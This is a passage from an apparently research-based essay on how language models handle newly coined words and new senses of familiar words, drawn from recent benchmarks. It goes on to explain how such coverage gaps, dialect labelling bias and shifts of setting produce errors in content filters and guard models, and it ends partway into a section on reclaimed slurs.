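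The likely reason is that a recent word has had little time to accumulate examples. Kim and colleagues counted how many documents in their own collection mentioned each word by the end of a model's cutoff year. The median was 6 documents for words up to a year old, 7 for words two to four years old and 14 for words of five years or more. Among words of similar age, models were better at defining those with more mentions. After the researchers accounted for mentions, age still made a difference of about 3.5 percentage points per year. The models' actual training data probably contained more mentions than this collection, so the figures show a pattern but not how many examples a model needs.

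A recently coined word usually starts among the rarest in a corpus. If it later becomes common, most of the text that uses it will be written after the cutoff. A model therefore may not have learned words coined shortly before its stated cutoff, and it has no examples of text written after that date.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *KoNeoBench*, using 1,785 neologisms from Korean newspapers. Most of the nine models they tested were released after most of the words had appeared, but scores were still low on many tasks. They argue that the cutoff therefore cannot be the only cause and that the words' low frequency probably contributes.

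### Recovering the words behind a new word

People often interpret an unfamiliar blend by working out which words went into it. Lee and colleagues tested this with 396 blends and abbreviations. For "danmato", the right answer is the Korean word for "sweet" plus "tomato". They measured coverage $c$, the share of the true source words that the model found in the right position, and precision $p$, the share of the model's proposed words that were right. The final score combines the two:

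$$F_1 = \frac{2cp}{c+p}.$$

"Ohaun", for example, comes from the words for "today", "day" and "exercise". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed "today", "lower body" and "exercise", which gives $c = p = 2/3$ and a score of 0.67. For a blend of "hell" and "Kosdaq", a Korean stock market, it proposed "health" and "doctor" and scored zero.

GPT-5.4 had the best average, 50.0 out of 100, and the mean for the nine models was 26.9. These scores look poor until one compares them with people's. Lee and colleagues gave 50 items per task to 20 native speakers, half of whom had studied linguistics as their main subject:

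| | Fill a gap | Find the source words | Find the word from a different specialist field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics majors | 75.0 | 63.4 | 76.2 |
| Other native speakers | 62.6 | 50.2 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0 | 51.0 | 82.0 |

The linguistics majors did significantly better than GPT-5.4 on the first two tasks, but the native speakers who had not studied linguistics did not. GPT-5.4 did significantly better than them on the third task. With 50 items and ten people in each group, the comparison can only detect fairly large differences. Still, it suggests that the best model was about as good as an ordinary native speaker at taking Korean blends apart, and that the other eight models were worse.

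A model can also explain a word correctly but fail to recover the phrase it came from. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms. Some are homophones, in which writers replace the characters of a phrase with others that sound similar. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 correctly explained one that stands for "lose one's wits". When asked for the original phrase, it gave a word for dementia, which is close in meaning but wrong. It failed to restore the original for 28% of the homophones it could explain. The scoring required an exact match, so a near-synonym counted as an error.

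Kim and colleagues asked models to identify how a word was formed, for instance by blending or abbreviation, first from the word alone and then with its definition. For words from before the cutoff, the definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy by only 3.3 points, from 53.9% to 57.2%. For later words, accuracy rose by 10.8 points, from 48.5% to 59.3%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that a definition adds little information if the model could have written it unaided. Among the older words, definitions raised accuracy by 0.2 points for those the models had already defined correctly and by 5.3 points for those they could not define.

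### Learning a word from one sentence

This may matter little in practice, because a filter rarely receives a word on its own. People learn much of their vocabulary from context, and a capable model might do the same with a word absent from its training data.

There is good evidence that context can help models with new words. In KoAGE, proprietary models chose the right word to fill a gap 85.9% of the time, even when they had been unable to define it. In KoNeoBench, a usage example raised models' average accuracy at assigning words to general categories of meaning from 37% to 51%. It also reduced their disadvantage on newer words when they wrote definitions.

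Choosing a word is much easier than explaining it. The wrong options in KoAGE included a near-synonym that clashed with the sentence, an expression that the collection process had rejected as a neologism, and another neologism of the same type. A model that can rule out all three will choose correctly without any information about the right answer. Proprietary models were less successful when they had to write definitions. For words they could not define without context, seeing one sentence that used the word let them define 39.8% of those from before the cutoff and 25.8% of the later ones.

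Models do better at choosing the right word than at defining it partly because definitions are graded strictly. Kim and colleagues compared the two tasks on 1,225 words that appeared in both. When proprietary models could not define a word alone, seeing it in one sentence let them define it exactly in 37.5% of cases and at least partly correctly in 70.5%. They chose the right word in 86.2%. Context therefore usually conveys roughly what a word means, and less often its precise meaning.

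For some decisions, knowing roughly what a new word means is enough. A filter that blocks all advertising for currencies only needs to recognize "quillcoin" as a currency. If the filter has to separate fraudulent currencies from legitimate ones, a partly correct definition may omit the detail it needs to tell them apart.

Sentences also differ in how many clues they give to a new word's meaning. "I lost my savings when quillcoin collapsed" gives more than "Ask me about quillcoin". The Korean benchmarks took their examples from published or recorded text, and Kim and colleagues had a language model check that each sentence used the word instead of defining it. In the Chinese study, a language model wrote the sentences from each word's definition, and people then filtered them. Sentences written this way may well contain more clues than an average post.

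Without context, Kimi-K2.5 defined the Chinese neologisms best, scoring 67.7%, while GPT-5.1 scored 50.9%. Those two models and DeepSeek-V3.2 all failed to define the same 1,058 expressions. Given one example sentence, they defined 37% to 50% of those, and even with three they defined only 53% to 67%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that much of the knowledge was already in the models and needed context to activate it. The models could also have inferred the meanings from the sentences alone, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

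Models do better still with more information about the word. In a small test on 46 to 55 words that appeared after each model's cutoff, three recent models exactly defined 17% to 42% of them when given one sentence and 52% to 70% when they could search the web.

All these definition scores depend on the language models that graded the answers. The grader in KoAGE agreed with a human on 91% of the definitions written from the word alone, but on only 72% of those written with a sentence for context, so the estimates of learning from context are less reliable. In the Chinese study, the grader agreed with the human majority on 95% of a sample of 1,000.

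KoNeoBench's ten-point scale is harder to interpret because it combines meaning with style. A well-written definition of the wrong thing can receive five points, three for style and two because neither it nor the reference expresses an attitude. The average rose from 5.9 to 7.2 when models received an example, and most of the improvement was in meaning. The grader was somewhat more lenient than a lexicographer who scored 250 of the definitions.

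Recent studies of English also find that context helps. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested models on 1,024 sentences containing queer slang. The models did worse than people, and did even worse when they weren't given the sentences. In a sample checked by hand, no definition was completely wrong when the model had the sentence, but some omitted cultural nuances. The study doesn't establish whether models do worse on recent slang than on established terms.

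*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) reports a test of whether models could recognize the topic of tweets about opioids from context. The researchers put invented slang into the tweets, so the models could not have seen the words before. A filter has a similar task, but identifying a tweet's topic takes less information than defining the slang word in it.

Most of the evidence on the effect of cutoffs comes from Korean. Kim and colleagues list three earlier English benchmarks of new words, but neither these nor the Chinese study divides its results at each model's cutoff. Korean speakers can cut and recombine syllables quite freely, and blends and abbreviations were among the hardest words for the models, so the percentages may not carry over to English.

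## Familiar words used in new senses

A tokenizer usually splits a newly coined word such as "quillcoin" into an unusual sequence of pieces, and a model's perplexity tends to rise at that word. An old word with a new sense lacks these signs. Drivers of electric cars, for example, use "ice" for a petrol or diesel car that occupies a charging space. The term probably comes from the abbreviation for "internal combustion engine", but in lower case it looks the same as the word for frozen water, which is common in training text.

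Zheng and colleagues call familiar words with new senses semantic neologisms. To measure how much these words stand out, they put each neologism into a gap in a passage, did the same with 5,000 common words, and ranked the results by perplexity. Semantic neologisms ranked 266 places better on average than other neologisms. But models produced the fewest correct definitions and translations for this group, because they tended to fall back on a word's most common meaning. The definition scores exaggerate the problem because the researchers asked for definitions without giving a sentence, and "frozen water" is a reasonable answer to "What is ice?" The translation scores are better evidence because the models had a whole sentence to work with.

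A phrase made of familiar words can mislead a model in the same way. In some bars, customers can order an "angel shot" to let the staff know that they are in danger and need help. One model in the study defined it as a cocktail made with whiskey and cream. The usual meanings of the words suggest a drink, and the code depends on bystanders assuming that it is one.

Much slang consists of existing words used in new senses. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, examined 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary and found that they split fairly evenly between coined words and existing words with new senses.

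### How context selects a sense

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, starts with the same vector for "ice" in every sentence. Each layer then revises the vector using the other words. Leaving out several details, the calculation is

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,W h_j.$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of the word at position $i$, the $h_j$ are the vectors of the words available to it, and $W$ is a matrix learned in training. The weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much each word contributes, and the network calculates them from the vectors. After many layers, the vector for "ice" in a sentence about chargers differs from the one in a sentence about drinks.

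Training sets both a word's starting vector and how the layers change it. If "ice" nearly always meant frozen water in the corpus, its starting vector mostly reflects that sense, and training has done little to make the layers move it towards cars when nearby words are about charging. When the surrounding text is short or vague, the vector stays close to the word's usual senses.

Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, tested this with two very common words. "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation, or it can be a conclusion that a parent draws from an empty bedroom. "May" can express permission or possibility. For each sense, the researchers averaged a model's vectors over labelled examples to make a prototype. They then assigned every other occurrence to whichever prototype its vector was closer to. One set of sentences came without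 context from parliamentary debates and film subtitles. In another set, an introductory sentence made the sense clear. The table gives the percentage that each model got right:

| Word and sense | Share of uses in mostly written English | GPT-2, no context | GPT-2, clear context | Pythia, no context | Pythia, clear context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| may (possibility) | 83% | 99 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
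| may (permission) | 17% | 26 | 97 | 27 | 90 |
| must (obligation) | 84% | 99 | 97 | 98 | 93 |
| must (conclusion) | 16% | 8 | 97 | 19 | 93 |

Without context, the models did far worse on the rarer senses than random guessing, which would be right half the time. With a clear introduction, the difference almost disappeared.

The two sets contain different kinds of text, so context may not explain the whole improvement. Başar and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing models on the same sentences with and without up to five preceding adult utterances, using recorded conversations between mothers and two-year-olds. When "must" expressed a conclusion, the added utterances raised GPT-2's accuracy from 26% to 75% and Pythia's from 58% to 77%.

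A model can also fail when a word gains no new sense and only the frequencies of its existing senses change. Mothers talking to small children use "must" for conclusions about 65% of the time, compared with 16% in mostly written English. GPT-2 tends to read "must" as obligation, which suits most written text, but in these conversations that tendency reduced its accuracy on "must" to 42% when it had no context.

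Reading direction accounts for some of the errors. GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right, so the vector for "must" cannot include information from the words after it. RoBERTa, which uses the text on both sides, got at least 87% right for every sense in the sentences without context. Most current chatbots also process text from left to right, but they answer after processing all of it, so testing the vector at the word itself probably understates their abilities. The largest model in the study, Pythia, has only 6.9 billion parameters. Başar and colleagues also took the frequencies of the senses from earlier corpus studies, because nobody has counted them in the models' own training data.

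A model has to learn to use context. Four small models, each trained on about five million words, got only 38% to 74% right even when the introduction made the sense clear.

### Why weak clues lose to a common sense

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much context it takes to overcome a common sense. Suppose that "ice" has only two senses, and that it means frozen water in 99% of its uses and a badly parked car in 1%. A post contains other words that are 20 times as likely to appear with the car sense as with the water sense. The probability of the car sense is then

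$$\frac{0.01 \times 20}{0.01 \times 20 + 0.99 \times 1} = \frac{0.20}{1.19} \approx 17\%.$$

The clue favours the new sense strongly, yet the old one remains about five times as probable. Two independent clues of this strength would together favour the new sense by 400 to 1. The result also depends on how common the new sense was to begin with:

| Share of uses with the new sense | No useful clue | One clue (20 to 1) | Two clues (400 to 1) |
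|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

The bottom row might describe a forum for electric car owners, where one clue is enough to tell which sense of a word is meant. A filter that receives a post from that forum without its source has to start from a figure closer to the top row.

This is only an analogy, because a transformer doesn't store a list of senses with their probabilities and its layers don't apply Bayes' rule. The analogy fails for a sense that was absent from the training text. Under Bayes' rule, a sense with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the context, but a language model can sometimes work out an unfamiliar meaning from the rest of the sentence.

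### Tests with a list of senses

Researchers have studied how to choose between a word's senses for decades, a task called word sense disambiguation. In the usual test, a program receives a word in context and picks one of its senses from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. For "fields" in "an ancient stone church stands amid the fields", the program has 17 options, including farmland, a battlefield and an open plain.

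Large models used to identify the intended sense of a word about as well as specialized programs but less well than people. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025), Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and a human expert on 400 items. GPT-4o scored 82.5% and the expert 91.25%. Navigli's survey *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that models still often misclassify less common senses.

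Newer models do much better. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested 57 models on up to 4,861 items each. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9%. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense would score 61.6%, so the other 38.4% of items use a less frequent one. Even if all of GPT-5.5's errors fell on those items, it would still have got

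$$1 - \frac{4.4}{38.4} \approx 89\%$$

of them right. The models therefore do not simply default to the commonest sense when they have a reasonable amount of context, which here included several neighbouring sentences.

The labels may slightly inflate the models' scores. Three lexicographers corrected 211 labels, but they reviewed only items on which most versions of GPT-5.5 had disagreed with the existing label. On the uncorrected labels, the best model scored 92.1%, and the same calculation gives a minimum of about 80% for the less frequent senses. But many of the remaining errors concern very fine distinctions, such as whether "study" means an investigation or the report on it. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, the top three models all scored close to 99%.

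A semantic neologism is harder than anything in this test, because the model chooses from a list that always contains the right sense. Philippov and colleagues describe their scores as upper bounds for that reason. A dictionary compiled before drivers began to complain about "ice" would list only the older senses, and the model would have to pick one of them. Finding a word's senses without a list is a separate task called word sense induction, which Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch consider unsolved in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*. The test items are also old, the newest coming from a 2015 evaluation, so current models have had years of text from which to learn even the rarer senses.

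### Changing senses and slang

Other datasets track changes in meaning over time. In the shared task SemEval-2020 Task 1, programs had to decide which words had changed meaning between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The best English entry was right for 73% of the words. It computed a context-dependent vector for each occurrence of a word and looked for clusters, on the assumption that each cluster represents a sense. TempoWiC, a later dataset, covers much shorter periods. It contains pairs of tweets from 2019 to 2021, and the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in both.

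In the twentieth century, "gay" gained the sense "homosexual" and gradually lost the sense "joyful". A yes-or-no label for whether a word's meaning changed cannot show both developments. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (Aloraini and Batista-Navarro, 2026) therefore records which senses 79 words gained and lost across three periods between 1980 and 2020. Each word has both slang and standard senses. For ten of the words, annotators also labelled the sense of every occurrence.

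With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4o chose the right sense of those ten words 77% to 83% of the time, depending on the period. Its macro-F1 was only 0.49 to 0.54. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for each sense, so a sense that appears five times counts as much as one that appears five hundred times. The difference means that GPT-4o did well on common senses but poorly on rare ones.

BERT-large, a much smaller and older model, was less accurate than GPT-4o in every period but had a higher macro-F1 in the latest one (0.66 against 0.54). Aloraini and Batista-Navarro had trained BERT-large on 750 artificial examples of each sense. This balance may have made the model less likely to favor common senses, although the two models' macro-F1 scores were almost the same in the two earlier periods.

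A simpler test uses the same ten words. For *The SlangTrack Dataset*, Aloraini, Nenadic and colleagues (2026) collected 12,712 passages from historical American texts and Twitter, and annotators marked each use as slang or standard. "Salty", for instance, is standard in "the soup is salty" and slang in "she was salty after losing". Two annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.887, where 1 is perfect agreement), and about 20% of the uses were slang. In earlier collections, such as the film subtitles that Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) assembled in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, a program can often succeed by recognizing typical slang words. In SlangTrack, a program must also use the context, because every word has both slang and standard uses.

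| Model | Share of slang uses found | Share of slang labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, trained on SlangTrack | 63% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 82% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, instructions and examples | 84% | 48% |

BERT-large missed over a third of the slang, as expected if the standard senses dominate. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake and labelled many standard uses as slang, so models do not always err towards the older sense. GPT-4o had probably already learned these slang senses, since they were all in dictionaries, and a prompt that asks about slang may make "slang" a more likely answer.

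BERT-large still tended to score higher on slang senses that were more common in the data. Its F1 scores for slang ranged from 0.60 to 0.91 on the five words that were slang in more than 20% of their uses, and from 0.42 to 0.63 on the other five. F1 scores fall when a sense is rare, even if the model is equally able to tell the senses apart, just as they do for a filter when few posts are harmful.

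How often a word takes each of its senses can also differ greatly between sources. In the historical texts, which run from 1980 to 2010, "salty" was mostly literal. On Twitter between 2010 and 2020, it was slang more than 70% of the time. The sources differ in formality as well as date, so not all of this difference is change over time.

### Why new senses are missing from the newest tests

None of these slang studies can show how a model handles a sense that arose after its training cutoff, because their texts end in 2020, well before GPT-4o's cutoff in 2023. The two large Korean benchmarks of neologisms contain much more recent words, but both Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues left out new senses of existing words because these are hard to date.

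Automatic searches for neologisms also tend to miss new senses. Both Korean projects looked mainly for strings absent from dictionaries, and Kim and colleagues removed candidates that matched a list of 1.7 million established forms. A Korean counterpart of "ice" would have been on that list. Zheng and colleagues found some English examples by looking for existing words whose Google searches had suddenly increased, but only 217 of the words in their collection are semantic neologisms.

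Generating examples with a language model would be a poor substitute. When Wu and Sun asked GPT-4o and Llama-3 for slang without specifying the type, both models coined new words far more often than they reused existing ones. A test set built this way would contain too few reused words, which are the cases already missing. Researchers could avoid the dating problem by giving an old word an invented sense, much as the study of opioid tweets used invented slang, but they would have to write contexts that give no more clues to the meaning than real posts do.

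### When context is enough

New senses are arguably a modest problem for the best current models. These models choose correctly among dozens of dictionary senses, including uncommon ones, and a single example sentence considerably improves models' definitions of words they could not define alone. In the sentence "an ice has been parked at the charger since noon, and its owner says diesel drivers pay taxes too," the mentions of parking, a charger and diesel drivers are clues. A capable model could probably infer from them that "ice" means a car with an internal combustion engine, even if it had never seen that sense before.

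Findings about learning unfamiliar words from example sentences apply only partly to familiar words used in new senses, because a familiar word already has an established sense that competes with the new one. The old sense can help when the new one extends it, as when "toxic" describes a relationship instead of a substance. But knowing that "iced" refers to frozen water doesn't help a model interpret it when drivers of electric cars use it to describe a charging space blocked by a parked petrol car.

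Short posts make a new sense much harder to recognise. "Ice in the charging bay again" could mean frozen water or a car with a combustion engine, particularly in winter, when both are plausible. The name of the forum or the previous messages can make up for the missing words, so a model that also receives them has a better chance of choosing the right sense. A definition in the prompt also helps, because it makes the new sense available as an option.

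More surrounding text helps a model only if it points to the right sense. Aloraini and colleagues examined 100 errors by their best model, a version of BERT-large with added information about sentiment and emotion. In 23 of them, nearby words such as insults or drug references pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Another 13 involved very long or very short passages, where useful clues were diluted or absent.

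Deliberate codes are the hardest case, because people choose them to fit the old sense. "Could I get an angel shot, please?" is a coded request for help, but at a bar it sounds like an ordinary drink order, and a longer transcript of the evening's orders would only strengthen that reading. To recognize the request, a model needs an explanation of the code, either from its training text or from its instructions.

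## How gaps in coverage become errors in content filters

A filter can misread a word and still make the right decision. If it takes "ice" to mean frozen water in a complaint about parking, it passes the post, which is harmless under either reading. A misreading causes an error only when it moves a text's score to the wrong side of the threshold. Whether the filter then blocks harmless text or passes harmful text depends partly on how it works.

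### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter flags any text that contains a word from a list of forbidden words and passes the rest. It misses a harmful word coined after someone wrote the list, even if the rest of the message makes the meaning obvious, unless the message also contains a listed word. It also flags harmless sentences that contain a listed word. Moderators can add a word in seconds, but this may only replace one kind of error with the other. For example, adding "gammon" lets the filter catch the insult but also makes it flag recipes for the meat.

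A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to occur in harmful texts. A new word contributes little evidence, so the decision usually depends on the familiar words around it, as in the naive Bayes spam filter. The classifier can also give too much weight to a word that appears almost only in harmful training examples, and so flag harmless texts that contain it.

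Many newer filters are large language models that judge a text against a written policy. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) traces this design to Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 whose policy has six categories of harm. These models can often work out an unfamiliar word from its parts or context. Developers can change some of these policies by editing the prompt. But a policy that fits into a prompt cannot cover every case, as Chance and Chang point out, so the model has to resolve the rest. It may pass a coded message that has an innocent reading, or flag a harmless message that sounds dangerous.

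The table gives the result one would expect from each design:

| Text | Word list | Trained classifier | Large model with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask me about quillcoin" (a new fraud) | False negative | Probably a false negative | Probably a false negative, unless the policy or the training text explains the word |
| "Claim your free quillcoin" | False negative, unless another word is on the list | Probably correct | Probably correct |
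| "Look at that gammon" (a recent insult) | False negative until someone adds the word | Probably a false negative | Correct if the model has learned the new sense and the context points to it |
| A reclaimed slur among friends | False positive | Probably a false positive | Correct or a false positive, depending on policy and context |

### Why the same people meet the errors again and again

Gaps in a corpus come in clusters. A corpus without a dialect lacks hundreds of its words, spellings and constructions, all used by the same speakers. Gaps also cluster when a corpus lacks a community's slang, the vocabulary of a game, a whole language, or everything people started to say after a certain date.

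Suppose a filter gets 40% of texts in one dialect wrong and 3% of all other texts. If these rates hold for harmless posts and the errors are independent, someone who writes ten harmless posts in the dialect has a 99% chance of having at least one flagged. For someone who writes ten harmless posts outside the dialect, the chance is 26%.

An overall error rate can hide this difference. If $w_g$ is the share of texts that belong to group $g$ and $e_g$ is the filter's error rate on that group, the total is

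$$E = \sum_g w_g e_g.$$

When the dialect makes up 1% of the test set, the total is

$$0.01 \times 40\% + 0.99 \times 3\% \approx 3.4\%.$$

On a platform where the dialect makes up 30% of the traffic, the same filter has an error rate of

$$0.30 \times 40\% + 0.70 \times 3\% = 14.1\%.$$

The filter is no worse at judging either kind of text. Only the mix has changed.

The test set also gives developers little reason to fix the problem. Halving the error rate on the dialect would lower the test result from 3.4% to 3.2%, which looks like noise, but it would lower the error rate on the platform from 14.1% to 8.1%. Reporting each group separately helps only if the test set is large enough. A test set of 1,000 texts would contain about ten in the dialect, and an error rate estimated from ten texts has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

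A high error rate for a group can have several causes, which need different remedies. The training data may have a gap in coverage, with too few texts of that kind or only harmful ones. Annotators may have misunderstood the texts and labeled them wrongly. People who understand a text may also disagree about whether a platform should allow it. More examples can close a gap in coverage, but if the same annotators label them, the new labels will have the same bias. Neither more examples nor better annotators can settle a disagreement about policy.

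### Identity terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), an early study of toxicity classifiers, describes a fairly clear case of missing coverage. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, and had 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

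The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a held-out sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{"gay"}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 58\%.$$

A classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" would have been right more than half the time on this data. Applied to other words, the same rule would have been right about 48% of the time for "queer" and 6% for "heterosexual".

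Dixon and colleagues kept the existing labels and added 4,620 extracts from Wikipedia articles that used identity terms harmlessly. They matched the extracts to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960. When they added the same number of random extracts instead, it fell to 0.946, so the improvement did not come just from having more text. On ordinary comments, the AUC hardly changed.

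Since the original labels stayed the same, a lack of harmless examples must have caused at least part of the bias. The gain was small, however, and template sentences are much simpler than what people write.

### Dialect and the people who label it

Labels were a larger part of the problem in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled and that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. They used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. The higher the estimate, the more often the workers had labelled the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in one collection) or abusive (0.35 in the other).

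A classifier trained on the first collection reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, it wrongly classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned English" (the paper's term). Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%).

These figures are compatible only if the collection contained few inoffensive tweets in African American English. The classifier mislabeled 5.7% of the dialect's tweets in total. If $n$ is the share of the dialect's tweets that the workers did not label "offensive", then the share wrongly flagged as offensive is $0.463\,n$. This cannot exceed 0.057, so $n$ is at most 12%. The workers therefore labeled at least 88% of the dialect's tweets in the test data offensive. A classifier could be highly accurate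 on such data by labeling nearly every tweet in the dialect offensive.

Part of this imbalance may come from how the tweets were collected. The collection's creators started from 1,000 terms in a database of hate speech, and only 17% of the 24,783 tweets were labeled neither "offensive" nor "hate speech". Such a search can leave a gap in coverage by missing most of the ordinary conversation in a dialect.

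To test the labels separately, Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others also received its likely dialect or instructions to consider the author's likely race. Workers rated African American English tweets as offensive to someone 42.5% of the time when they saw only the text, 33.1% when they were also given the dialect, and 30.1% when they were asked to consider race. The tweets were the same, so the labels depended on what the workers were told about the author.

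The experiment does not show which ratings were right. About 75% of the workers who rated the tweets were white, and some of those who received the extra information may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

A later test found a similar difference in toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran it on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard American English. For the category "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. The median toxicity score in African American English was only about 0.05, so most tweets in the dialect would have passed at an ordinary threshold, and a minority with high scores raised the average. Ghimire found no threshold, apart from the extremes, at which the classifier flagged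 the same share of tweets in both dialects.

These averages are weaker evidence of error than the 2019 results, because Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless without anyone checking them and relied on a program to identify the dialect. Some of the difference could come from tweets that were abusive, and the test cannot separate a gap in coverage from biased labels in toxic-bert's training data.

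In a cleaner comparison that changed only one word, toxic-bert gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68 and the same sentence with "Muslim" a score of 0.90. A platform with a threshold of 0.70 would flag only the second sentence, even if its written rules treated the two religions identically.

### When people began talking to chatbots

The classifiers in these studies produced too many false positives for certain groups. A change of setting can instead cause false negatives. When chatbots became popular, some developers checked users' messages with filters built for social media, where people usually state their views directly. People talking to a chatbot ask questions and give instructions, so these filters can miss a politely worded request for abusive text.

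Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. They found 7.1% of them toxic. On the test half of this data, four existing filters performed as follows:

| Filter | Toxic messages caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 11.7% | 84.3% |
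| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% |

Three of the filters missed most of the toxic messages. HateBERT caught most of them, but about 15 of every 16 messages it flagged were harmless. The same change of setting therefore produced mainly false negatives in some filters and many false positives in another.

Perspective's true recall was probably even lower. Lin and colleagues used its scores to set aside messages that were very likely harmless, then calculated recall only from messages that people had labelled, which excluded any toxic message with a very low Perspective score.

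Training the same model, RoBERTa, on different datasets showed how much the training data mattered. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right, was 72.1 when trained on ToxicChat and 42.7 when trained on six older datasets combined. The best of the older datasets on its own was ConvAbuse, with 51.6. Like ToxicChat, ConvAbuse comes from conversations with AI systems, so training data from a similar setting helped more than a mixture of sources.

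Part of the difference comes from labeling rather than a gap in coverage, because the model trained on ToxicChat had also learned what the dataset's four annotators counted as toxic. That included "jailbreaks", messages meant to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, which social media filters did not need to flag. But jailbreaks can explain only a small part of the missed messages. They made up about a quarter of the toxic messages, and leaving them out would raise recall to only about 3% for Perspective and 12% for OpenAI's filter.

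### Guard models on unfamiliar sources

These filters date from 2023 or earlier. Their successors are guard models, language models trained specifically to judge whether messages and answers are safe. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested several guard models on GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 items from nine earlier datasets.

They first relabelled every item according to one scheme with 15 categories of harm. They kept the label where three language models agreed, and people decided the other 12,327 cases. The original datasets used different definitions, so without the relabelling, a model could have appeared to fail on a new source only because that source had a different policy.

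Mo and colleagues then trained the guard models on seven of the sources and tested them on new items from those seven and on the two remaining sources, one of which was ToxicChat.

| Guard model | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 88.2 | 84.8 | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 88.6 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 65.6 |
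| Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.2 | 83.1 | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0 | 81.5 | 91.3 | 36.9 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points, but F1 fell by 24 to 54. F1 fell partly because unsafe items were much rarer in the new sources.

The two scores together show that there was also a real loss of recall. Let $E$ be the share of all items that a model gets wrong, and $T$ the share of all items that are unsafe and that it correctly flags. Then

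$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T + E}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{F_1\,E}{2(1 - F_1)}.$$

On the new sources, $T$ is 15.4% for ShieldGemma-9B, so at least that share of the items was unsafe. For Qwen3Guard-8B, $T$ is only 5.4%. It therefore caught at most 5.4/15.4, or 35%, of the unsafe items. On the familiar sources, the same formula gives 57.5%, and even if all of the model's errors there were misses, its recall was

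$$\frac{57.5}{57.5 + 11.0} \approx 84\%.$$

Most of this loss did not show up in accuracy because the new sources contained mostly safe items. A filter that passed every item would have been between 76% and 85% accurate, a range that includes Qwen3Guard-8B's 81.5%.

All the items were labeled under the same scheme, so different definitions are unlikely to explain most of the fall in recall. The models had probably learned features of the seven training sources that did not carry over to the other two. LlamaGuard3-8B and ShieldGemma-9B lost much less than the two Qwen models, although all four had similar scores on familiar sources. A developer choosing by those scores would have picked one of the Qwen models.

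Language is another source of clustered gaps. Stepanov and Smechov cite research in which guard models built mainly for English failed to generalize to other languages. Harmful content could get past them when translated, and some culture-specific harms have no English counterpart for a model to learn from.

### Reclaimed slurs

Gaps in coverage and disputes about policy are especially hard to separate for reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang tested Perspective API, four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts, each containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. At least five members of the community concerned had labelled the slur in each post as reclaimed or derogatory, and Chance and Chang used the majority label.

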